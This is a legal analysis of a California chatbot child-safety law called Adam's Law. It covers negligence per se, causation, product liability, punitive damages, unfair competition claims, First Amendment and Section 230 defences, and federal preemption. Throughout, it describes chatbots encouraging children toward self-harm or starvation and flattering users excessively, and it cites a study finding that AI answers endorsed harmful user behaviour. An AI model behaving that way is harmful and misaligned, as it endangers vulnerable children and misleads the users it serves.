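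Extra defendants matter most when the operator has run out of money. Under a 1986 California law described in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's June 2026 analysis of the bill, each party at fault can owe all of a plaintiff's economic loss, but only its own share of other losses such as suffering. Suppose a jury values a boy's medical costs at $50,000 and his suffering at $300,000, and assigns 80% of the fault to a bankrupt operator and 20% to its model supplier. The supplier could have to pay all the medical costs and $60,000 for suffering, for a total of $110,000.

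California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a teenager who spent $1,300 because of a chatbot's flattery would need Adam's Law to recover the money. The statute also provides attorney's fees, which may cover much of the work on the negligence and product liability claims. In *Reynolds Metals v. Alperson* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer need not divide up time spent on an issue common to a claim that carries fees and one that does not. What the chatbot told the child would usually be such an issue.

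### How negligence per se works

In an ordinary negligence suit, the jury decides what a reasonable company would have done. Negligence per se lets the plaintiff use a safety statute as the standard instead. Under Evidence Code section 669, the court presumes that the defendant was careless if the plaintiff establishes four elements. The table applies them to a case in which an operator never installed the one-hour session limit and a 13-year-old hurt herself after its chatbot encouraged self-harm in the third hour of a session.

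| Element | Who normally decides | How it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation | Jury | Usage logs show a three-hour session |
| The violation caused death or injury to a person or property | Jury | A limit would have ended the session before the dangerous replies |
| The statute was designed to prevent this kind of event | Judge | Probably, since the limit is one of several protections against harm from chatbots |
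| The victim belongs to the class the statute protects | Judge | She was a child user |

The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), requires jurors who find the first two elements to find the operator negligent unless it has an excuse. A family that cannot establish the elements may still try to prove ordinary negligence.

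The fourth element excludes most plaintiffs other than children. A school district that paid for counselling after chatbots harmed its pupils would have trouble meeting it, and might not have a negligence claim at all. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

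The presumption is most useful for fixed rules such as the session limit. In *Drury v. Ryan*, a car crash case, the trial judge read jurors the traffic rule but would not instruct them on negligence per se. The jury found for the driver, and the Court of Appeal reversed (Horvitz & Levy's *Negligence per se instruction required* (2025)). The presumption adds little to section 21812(d)(5), which requires only reasonable measures, because the family already has to persuade the jury that the operator's measures were unreasonable.

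An operator's published child safety policy would not trigger the presumption of negligence, because it is not a statute, ordinance or regulation. In a 2025 nightclub case, the Court of Appeal declined to treat even a breach of a government land-use permit as negligence per se, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Violation of conditional use permit is not negligence per se* (2025).

An operator can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a prudent person who wanted to comply would have done. Judges should allow this excuse only in special cases, and only with evidence of an attempt to comply, according to the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*. An operator whose carefully tested session limit failed because of an unforeseeable fault in a phone might qualify.

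### When the operator must disprove causation

Under Section 669, courts presume carelessness but not causation, which is often harder to prove in a chatbot case. Two advocacy groups asked the Legislature to copy a New York bill that went further. Under that bill, if a child harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the court would presume the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The Assembly Judiciary Committee worried that this might make courts appear to favour one side, and the enacted law has no such presumption.

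California judges can sometimes shift the burden of proof on causation to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool with neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Under the authorities cited in the standard jury instruction, the plaintiff must first show a substantial probability that the violation caused the injury.

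A family could compare a missing crisis referral to the missing lifeguard in *Haft*, since nobody can know how the child would have responded to a counsellor. The operator could reasonably reply that the deaths in *Haft* left no record, while a chatbot leaves a transcript that may show how the child reacted to earlier offers of help.

### Duties that families cannot enforce directly

Families have no private claim over a missing age check, risk assessment or audit, but they may try to use those breaches to prove negligence. Section 669 covers any statute, even one the plaintiff cannot sue under. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Sierra-Bay Federal Land Bank Association v. Superior Court* (1991), a plaintiff who relies on negligence per se is suing for negligence and uses the statute only to prove part of that claim. Families could add that the Legislature expressly barred indirect enforcement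 through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) but not through negligence suits.

Operators would point out that in June 2026 the bill allowed private claims for violations generally, and that the Legislature later limited those claims to violations of five paragraphs. A judge might infer that the Legislature wanted only prosecutors to enforce the rest. The judge would be free to act on that inference, since the California Supreme Court has said that a statute sets the standard in a negligence case only because a court accepts it.

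The families' argument seems stronger, at least for duties whose breach can lead directly to an injury. Suppose an operator learns in March 2028 that a boy has seriously hurt himself because of its chatbot but does not tell his parents, and the boy dies in May. Section 21812.5 requires notice to parents, and an obvious reason for that duty is to prevent a second injury. The argument also works well for age checks under section 21811. If a 14-year-old gets into an adults-only service that never checked her age, she could use the chatbot only because the check was missing.

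The argument is weaker for other duties. A family could rarely show that an audit would have prevented an injury. The argument may also fail for the ban on selling children's data, because section 669 requires death or injury to a person or property, and a loss of privacy may not count as either.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

Negligence per se does not help with strict product liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness. Adam's Law may still be useful evidence in those claims if California courts treat chatbots as products.

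In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. After July 2027, an operator would have trouble proving that memory limits or break reminders are impractical for children when its competitors must provide them. *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a case about a pickup truck without electronic stability control, supports this use of competitors' designs because the same court held that evidence of industry practice can be relevant to the second test.

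In a failure-to-warn claim, the family must show that the company knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time. A risk assessment that identifies the danger would largely settle that question.

### Suits over earlier conduct

California courts presume that a new law does not apply to past events unless the Legislature clearly says otherwise. The presumption is especially strong for laws that create new duties or penalties, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. Adam's Law contains no statement that it is retroactive, and the delay until July 2027 suggests that it is not.

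Families in pending cases cannot avoid this rule through negligence per se. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), a roofer sued a general contractor over a scaffold collapse in December 1998. The Legislature later allowed plaintiffs like him to use state workplace safety rules to prove negligence. The California Supreme Court held that the change did not apply to his accident, and he lost the judgment he had won at trial. The Raines are in a similar position because Adam died before the Legislature passed either chatbot law. A family suing over events in 2026 could try to use SB 243's duties to prove negligence, but not those of Adam's Law.

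The date of the company's conduct matters more than the date of the suit. From 1988 to 1997, a California statute gave tobacco companies immunity from certain suits. In *Myers v. Philip Morris*, decided in 2002, the California Supreme Court held that the immunity still covered conduct from those years even if the smoker's claim arose after the repeal. A girl who used a chatbot from March to October 2027 and fell ill in November could therefore base a claim under section 21812(d) only on the company's conduct from July onward. She would have to show that the company's breaches in those months were a substantial factor in her illness.

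Adam's Law might still indirectly influence cases about conduct that predates it. A jury can find that a careful company would have limited long sessions in 2025, even though no statute required it. The family's expert could explain why without mentioning Adam's Law. A judge would probably be reluctant to let jurors hear about the statute, because they might treat it as binding on earlier conduct.

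Safety features that a company added later may be better evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the rule against using such changes to prove negligence does not apply to strict liability claims. The Raines could therefore try to use OpenAI's parental controls to support their design defect claim. OpenAI could ask the judge to exclude the evidence as unfairly prejudicial.

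### Whether compliance is a defence

Adam's Law has no safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects companies from liability if they comply. Under California's general rule, obeying a statute does not prove that a defendant was careful. In *Jacobs Farm v. Western Farm Service* (2010), a company sprayed pesticides that drifted in fog onto an organic herb farm. The Court of Appeal held that the farm could sue even if the company had followed the pesticide laws.

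Operators will prefer to cite *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin that carried an English warning about Reye's syndrome, and he developed the disease. The law required the warning only in English. The California Supreme Court adopted that requirement as the standard of care, so the manufacturer was not negligent for omitting a Spanish warning. The court reasoned that lawmakers and regulators were better placed to decide which languages a label needed.

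The conflict between these cases could matter when an operator detects an imminent threat of suicide and connects the child to a crisis line without alerting her linked parent, as section 21812(d)(1) allows. The operator could cite *Ramirez* and argue that the Legislature considered the question and left the decision to operators. The parents could cite section 21817, under which Adam's Law does not "relieve an operator from any duties" under other law.

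Section 21817 probably prevents compliance with Adam's Law from being a complete defence, but a jury may still give compliance considerable weight. It should carry the most weight where the Legislature chose a precise figure. For example, a family would struggle to show that one hour was too long for an ordinary session. The family would have a much better case if the operator's own system had flagged a child as suicidal twenty minutes into the session and the operator had done nothing because forty minutes remained.

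### The defence that the AI acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm, so a company cannot defend itself by blaming its chatbot for a harmful reply. The bill's author linked it to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

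The Legislature acted although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its main example of an attempt was Air Canada, which described its chatbot as a separate legal entity after the chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

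Under Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, an operator cannot escape liability by arguing that its chatbot decided on its own to encourage a child to starve herself. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation and foreseeability, but the final text allows both, along with evidence that someone else was at fault. An operator can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's reply. Jurors may find this argument hard to tell apart from the prohibited one, and judges will have to enforce the distinction.

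AB 316 would probably change little in *Raine*. OpenAI's main defences are that Adam misused ChatGPT and that his death had other causes, and the statute allows both. If OpenAI tried to blame ChatGPT's autonomy, it could argue that AB 316 does not apply to events in 2025. The family might reply that AB 316 only clarified existing law. The California Supreme Court explained in *McClung v. EDD*, a 2004 harassment case, that whether a statute clarifies existing law is a separate question from whether it applies retroactively. The fact that no defendant has succeeded with the autonomy defence would support the family.

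### Punitive damages under the general law

Even if courts refuse punitive damages on a claim under Adam's Law, a family can seek them under Civil Code section 3294 in a negligence or product liability claim. Because carelessness is not enough, the family would probably try to prove malice, which includes despicable conduct that consciously disregards other people's safety.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) shows how a product case can meet that test. A 13-year-old boy suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a rear collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and the company could have reduced it cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced amount. A chatbot company would face a similar argument if its product failed crisis tests and it released the product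 without making an inexpensive fix.

To win punitive damages from a corporation, the family would also have to show that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as an employee with substantial authority over decisions that determine corporate policy. A junior engineer who ignored a failed test would probably not qualify, but a head of product who decided to release the chatbot despite the failed test might.

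An operator may breach Adam's Law by misreading it in good faith, so a breach does not by itself prove malice. Evidence that the operator knew of a child safety duty and chose to ignore it would be much stronger.

### The bar on private unfair competition claims

Section 21816(c) stops private plaintiffs from basing a UCL claim on a breach of Adam's Law. The UCL normally lets a plaintiff who has lost money or property sue over a violation of almost any other law. The plaintiff can get an injunction or money back, but not damages.

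A suit against several AI companies illustrates the kind of claim the bar takes away. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the UCL to seek to stop what the four groups describe as catastrophic risks. The groups name five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and also allege a public nuisance (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)). They want a judge to halt the development and deployment of new models.

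The nonprofits say they lost something because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). That theory has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue under the UCL because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

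Without section 21816(c), Heat Initiative could try the same approach against an operator with no session limits. It could spend staff time warning parents, then ask a court to order the operator to add session limits. Section 21816(c) bars this. Under Adam's Law itself, only a harmed child or the Attorney General can seek such an order.

The bar probably does not protect an operator from UCL claims that rest on another law. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court let a policyholder bring a UCL claim for false advertising, even though she could not sue privately under California's insurance practices statute over much of the same conduct. SB 243 has no equivalent of section 21816(c), so a private plaintiff who had lost money could also base a UCL claim on an operator's lack of a suicide protocol.

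A parent who paid $15 a month for an app because its website falsely promised crisis referrals might sue for a refund. The operator would object that the promise merely described its duties under Adam's Law. The parent's best answer would be that the claim is based on the false promise and would exist even without Adam's Law.

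## Constitutional and federal challenges

By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of a lawsuit seeking to strike down Adam's Law. Technology companies have quickly challenged some of California's other laws on children's internet use. In November 2026 Meta, TikTok and Google sued over a new ban on addictive social media features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Their complaints rely on the First Amendment and Section 230 (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*).

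An operator can raise the same arguments in its defence when a family or prosecutor sues, instead of suing first. That may suit OpenAI, which asked the governor to sign the bill and would look inconsistent if it sued to challenge the law a year later.

### How California's earlier laws fared

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has challenged two California laws that resemble parts of Adam's Law. The Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 (AB 2273) covers online services that children are likely to use. Its penalties follow the same per-child formula as those in Adam's Law, but the amounts are half as large. SB 976, from 2024, restricts social media feeds that select posts using information about the user.

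The rulings so far are preliminary. A judge who thinks a challenger will probably win can block a law while the case continues. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its message, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that affects speech without regard to its message faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy.

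NetChoice mostly brought facial challenges, which attack a provision in general instead of its use against one company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court required these challengers to identify the full range of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones are substantial in number compared with the legitimate ones. NetChoice has often failed to do this. A district judge twice blocked the whole Design Code, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed most of both orders. In the second appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote that the association had not built the record it needed to defeat the law's coverage definition or its age estimation rule.

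The court kept two other parts of the Design Code blocked because they were too vague. Marmor's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) identifies the vague terms as "materially detrimental," "best interests" and "well-being." EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law, fairly described the decision as a rebuke to NetChoice in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) was also right to stress that several of the law's most consequential provisions remain blocked.

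SB 976 has also largely survived. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld its rule that children's accounts must be private by default, because the rule satisfied intermediate scrutiny (JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025)). The court blocked a rule letting parents hide the number of likes on posts, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. It also ruled that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf, so Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own suits and explained how their feeds work.

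PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose* reports that Judge Edward Davila refused in August 2026 to block the feed rules despite those explanations. He distinguished two stages in each company's system. In the first, the company removes posts that break its written rules, which is an expressive judgment. In the second, software ranks the remaining posts by how likely the user is to watch or like them, which he found conveys no message. He added that further evidence could change the result.

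| Provision | Latest ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design Code: reports on risks to children | Blocked, 2024 | Probably violates the First Amendment |
| Design Code: age estimation | Allowed, March 2026 | NetChoice lacked the record for a facial challenge |
| Design Code: limits on data use and dark patterns | Blocked, March 2026 | Too vague |
| SB 976: limits on notifications | Blocked, December 2024 | Probably violates the First Amendment |
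| SB 976: hiding like counts | Blocked, September 2025 | Depends on content, and the state had a milder alternative |
| SB 976: private accounts by default | Allowed, September 2025 | Satisfies intermediate scrutiny |
| SB 976: personalised feeds and a one-hour default limit on them | Allowed, August 2026 | The ranking conveys no message |
| SB 976: age checks | Undecided | The duty does not begin until 2027 |

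### Age checks

The age rule in Adam's Law looks fairly safe from a facial challenge. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites and let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while NetChoice's suit continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). The Mississippi order provides only limited support, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

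California can also point out that section 21811 does not require age checks, since an operator may apply the child protections to every user instead. Operators would answer that this choice limits adults to two hours a day until they prove their age. In its complaint against SB 976, NetChoice (2024) relied on Supreme Court decisions that a state may not impede adults' access to speech to protect minors.

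The method for determining browser users' ages is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge because Adam's Law takes it from SB 976. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on the SB 976 standard because it would not apply until 2027 and the state had not yet written regulations. Both reasons will soon cease to apply. If a court then found the standard unconstitutional, an operator could use the same reasoning against Adam's Law. The age signal from a phone's operating system is a separate method and could survive such a ruling.

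### Time limits, notifications and memory

Davila's decision to allow SB 976's one-hour default limit on feeds helps California defend the time limits in Adam's Law, but a child who reaches the SB 976 limit can still search for and watch anything on the platform. A child who reaches the two-hour limit in Adam's Law cannot use the operator's companion chatbots at all until the next day, and nobody can change that if no parent has linked an account.

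The companies in the SB 976 case cited *United States v. Playboy* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that led cable operators to block sexual programming for two-thirds of the day. Davila distinguished *Playboy* because SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms. A chatbot operator could cite *Playboy* more effectively, since a two-hour daily limit leaves a child without access for the other 22 hours. California would reply that the child chooses when to use the two hours, and that the limit applies regardless of what the conversation is about.

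The operator's best example would be a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork, which TechNet raised when it opposed the bill. A court might find the limit reasonable for an app that simulates a girlfriend but too broad when applied to a student revising chemistry. NetChoice raised a similar objection to a Virginia law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media platform, arguing that parents already had tools to limit use (MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues Virginia Over Law Limiting Teens' Social Media Use*). A federal judge preliminarily blocked the law in February 2026.

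The ban on push notifications may be the most vulnerable default. SB 976 restricted notifications only at night and during school hours, and Davila still blocked that restriction. Earlier drafts of Adam's Law restricted notifications during similar hours, but the enacted version turns them off all day. California could argue that a message from a simulated friend puts more pressure on a child than an alert about a new post. The memory default is easier to defend because it concerns how a service handles a child's information, as does the private-account default that the Ninth Circuit upheld.

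### Notices and risk assessments

Courts give states more freedom to require factual statements from businesses. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a company to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The Assembly Judiciary Committee expected the bill's notices to survive under this test. That seems right for the notice that a child is talking to an AI system, since that fact is not open to serious dispute.

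NetChoice's October 2026 suit against another California law, AB 56, shows how Adam's Law might be challenged. AB 56 requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings, and NetChoice says this forces them to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). Even if NetChoice wins, the effect on Adam's Law should be small, because a statement that ChatGPT is a machine is much less contested than a warning that social media harms children.

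The risk assessment requirement is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the Design Code's risk reports because they required companies to form opinions about which material might harm children and then reduce children's exposure to it. Adam's Law also requires operators to assess and mitigate psychological harm, which is hard to do without judging what the chatbot says. California's best answer is that Adam's Law makes companies test their own product, whereas the Design Code made them judge other people's speech. Operators also do not have to publish the assessment itself.

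### Limits on what a chatbot may say

Section 21812(d)(5) depends most heavily on content, so an operator would probably focus its free speech challenge on that provision. California's lawyers would first argue that a chatbot's replies receive little or no constitutional protection.

In July 2026, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the First Amendment protects a company's speech because people choose the message, whereas a chatbot produces text one piece at a time without anyone deciding on a message beforehand. They relied on Justice Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that protection may weaken as an AI system acts with more autonomy. They also discussed a possible line between conventional software, whose programmer writes the rules, and machine learning, in which the system infers patterns that its makers may not be able to predict. They concluded,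 quoting the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, that AI "operating on its own" can be stopped.

Sunstein's position helps California less than that phrase suggests. In a passage the staff also quote, he warns that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. The staff cite Eugene Volokh and two co-authors for the point that AI has no self to express, but those scholars argued in a 2023 article that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, largely because users have a right to hear it and use it in their own speech.

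Character.AI made the free speech argument in the first motion to dismiss in a chatbot suit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes another argument, that restricting output also affects users' right to receive information. Children have that right too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The committee's staff doubted that courts would extend children's right to receive information to machine-generated text. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the company invoke its users' rights but did not decide whether the chatbot's replies were speech.

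Developers may also claim the replies as their own expression. NetChoice made a version of this argument in support of xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, which NetChoice said interfered with "editorial discretion". OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT are good evidence for such a claim, because people decided what they should contain. Davila's distinction could similarly divide a chatbot's behaviour. A rule that a chatbot must discuss suicide gently looks like a human editorial judgment, while excessive flattery that emerges because users rate flattering answers highly looks more like a feed that reflects a user's own preferences.

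If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the outcome of a First Amendment challenge will probably differ among the 14 kinds of behaviour. The bans on obscenity and child sexual abuse material cover speech that the First Amendment does not protect. California has a strong case for restricting encouragement of self-harm. The rules on gifts, purchases and advertising mostly regulate commercial speech, which courts protect less. A chatbot that claims to be human is making a false statement to a child.

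California would find it harder to defend the limits on flattery, emotional reliance and claims of special understanding. The committee's staff described the bill as generally targeting content that could make a human adult liable if he said it to a child. That is true of sexual grooming, but an adult may lawfully tell a child that her poem is brilliant or that he understands her better than anyone. California would need evidence that such statements do more damage when they come from a chatbot. The staff cite a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. It also found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. These effects are far milder than the harms that led to the law, and a court applying strict scrutiny would want evidence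 about children.

Vagueness is a separate problem. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, objected that nobody could comply with the bill's ban on "excessive sycophancy". The Legislature replaced it with a ban on excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context", but operators must still guess how warmly a chatbot may praise a 12-year-old's drawing. Other changes made the law easier to defend. According to CalMatters's record of the bill, the Legislature dropped a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, which resembled the broad terms that failed in the Design Code. The ban on dark patterns is also narrower than the Design Code's, because it covers only the controls that Adam's Law requires.

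An operator that cannot get one of these limits struck down entirely could still raise a constitutional defense in a particular case. For example, it might argue that the First Amendment bars a jury from awarding damages over its chatbot telling a lonely 17-year-old that it was always there to listen. The operator would need evidence about only its own chatbot, so the difficulty that defeated NetChoice's facial challenges would matter much less.

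### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state laws, so where it applies, it can defeat claims by both families and prosecutors.

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it and has no immunity for it. A chatbot composes new replies using a model the company trained and instructed, so the natural reading is that the company is at least partly responsible for them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied a website immunity for discriminatory questions it had written, but granted it immunity for comments users wrote in an open text box. A chatbot's reply is more like the website's questions than the users' comments.

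Operators could respond that a model learns from other people's text and follows a user's instructions. That argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats a passage from a website almost word for word. It is weaker but still plausible when a user designed the character. If a Character.AI user wrote a persona that praises starvation, the company could say the user supplied the dangerous idea. The child's family would answer that the company's model generated the sentence the child read.

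No appellate court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot operators. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT, but on ordinary defamation grounds. Recent social media rulings do little to help operators. Massachusetts's highest court held in April 2026 that Section 230 does not shield Meta from the state's claims about addictive design, as PPC Land notes. In the Design Code litigation, the district judge found that NetChoice was unlikely to win on Section 230, although Smith records that this was partly because the parties had said too little about it.

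Even a broad immunity would leave much of Adam's Law enforceable. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit to proceed because it concerned the company's own design, not anything a user had published. The same reasoning would apply to a claim over a missing session limit or parental control, regardless of who counts as the author of the chat.

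Operators will also find it awkward to combine a Section 230 defense with a First Amendment defense. A company that claims a chatbot's reply as its own expression must say that it made the choices behind the reply, but to claim immunity under Section 230 it must say that the content came from others. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia noticed a similar tension and held that recommendations that count as a platform's own speech fall outside Section 230. A company can plead alternative theories, but a family's lawyer would use its statements on each theory to rebut the other.

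### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. It also put some federal broadband funding at risk for states that kept them.

The order asked White House advisers to propose a federal law displacing state AI rules, but told them not to propose displacing lawful state protections for children. This child safety exception is narrower than some summaries imply, because the order's instructions to the litigation task force do not include it. The Justice Department could therefore sue over Adam's Law without contradicting the order's wording, although a suit against a law named after a dead child would be politically damaging.

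The order cannot invalidate a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that Adam's Law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, probably with the same arguments that companies use. The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress would leave states free to enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children, a category that may not include a statute written only for chatbots.

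Congress could displace Adam's Law much more easily. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on children's online privacy and safety. Key senators had already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. The bill would affect Adam's Law only if it were enacted, and the effect would depend on the wording of the final preemption clause.

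| If the federal law displaces | Likely effect on Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Only state laws that protect children less | None, where California's duty is stricter |
| State laws that conflict with it | An operator would escape a duty only where it could not comply with both laws, or where California's rule obstructed the federal one |
| Any state law that "relates to" the same subject | Families and prosecutors could lose most or all claims on the subjects that the federal law covers |

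The last wording would be the most dangerous, because the Supreme Court has read "relating to" very broadly in other federal statutes. A clause that preserved ordinary injury suits would still let families sue for negligence, but they could no longer use the preempted duties to establish a presumption of negligence.

Adam's Law overlaps with the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which regulates how services collect data from children under 13 and displaces inconsistent state rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that COPPA does not displace state claims over conduct it also forbids. California's data rules should therefore mostly survive, and COPPA contains little about chatbot design.

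### What section 21818 does

Section 21818 bars reading Adam's Law to require an action "that violates federal law". Suppose a 12-year-old seriously harms herself and the operator preserves her chats, as section 21812.5 requires. Her parents then use their right under COPPA to have the operator delete her information. If federal law does not allow the operator to keep the chats, section 21818 lets it delete them without breaking Adam's Law.

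An operator cannot rely on the section merely because federal law allows what California forbids. No federal law requires a chatbot to flatter children, so an operator can stop the flattery without violating federal law. Section 230 is instead a defence to liability, which an operator would have to invoke directly.

### Which liabilities would survive

Section 4 of the act makes its provisions severable, so if a court strikes down one, the others remain in force where they can work without it. California courts also ask whether they can remove the invalid words cleanly, whether the rest still functions, and whether the Legislature would have enacted the rest alone. Section 4 creates a presumption in favour of keeping the rest. It also covers invalid applications, so a judge could exempt homework tools from the time limits but keep the limits for romantic companions.

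| If a court struck down | Claims that families would keep | Effect on prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits and the notification default | Crisis protocol, safeguards, memory, AI notice and harmful replies | They lose penalties for those defaults only |
| All limits on replies in section 21812(d)(5) | The other four paragraphs | They lose penalties for harmful replies, but could still act on a missing crisis protocol |
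| Risk assessments | All five paragraphs, though the duty to address "identified" risks would be weaker | They lose penalties for missing assessments |
| The whole of section 21811 on ages | Possibly none | They could lose most of the statute |

The last row reflects the definition of an operator, which for most duties refers to ages determined under section 21811. If a court struck down that section, companies would argue that nobody could meet the definition. The court might preserve the duties by applying them to companies that know they have child users, but the text does not easily support that reading. A court is more likely to strike down only one method of checking ages, which would leave the definition usable.

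Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's protections for known minors. Because the repeal is a separate provision, the severability clause could preserve it even if a court struck down the new duties, leaving children with neither set of protections. A family could argue that the Legislature would never have repealed the old duties without replacing them. That argument seems persuasive if a court strikes down most of section 21812. SB 243's suicide protocol would remain either way, unless a court found the same constitutional flaw in it.

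An early industry victory in court might also give operators only limited protection. Companies usually ask a federal court to stop the Attorney General from enforcing a law. Such an order would not normally bind families, who could still sue in state court under section 21816(b), and district attorneys might argue that it did not bind them either. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have generally had to limit these orders to what the plaintiffs need. An order that OpenAI obtained might therefore leave its competitors exposed to penalties, and OpenAI would still have to defend each family's suit.
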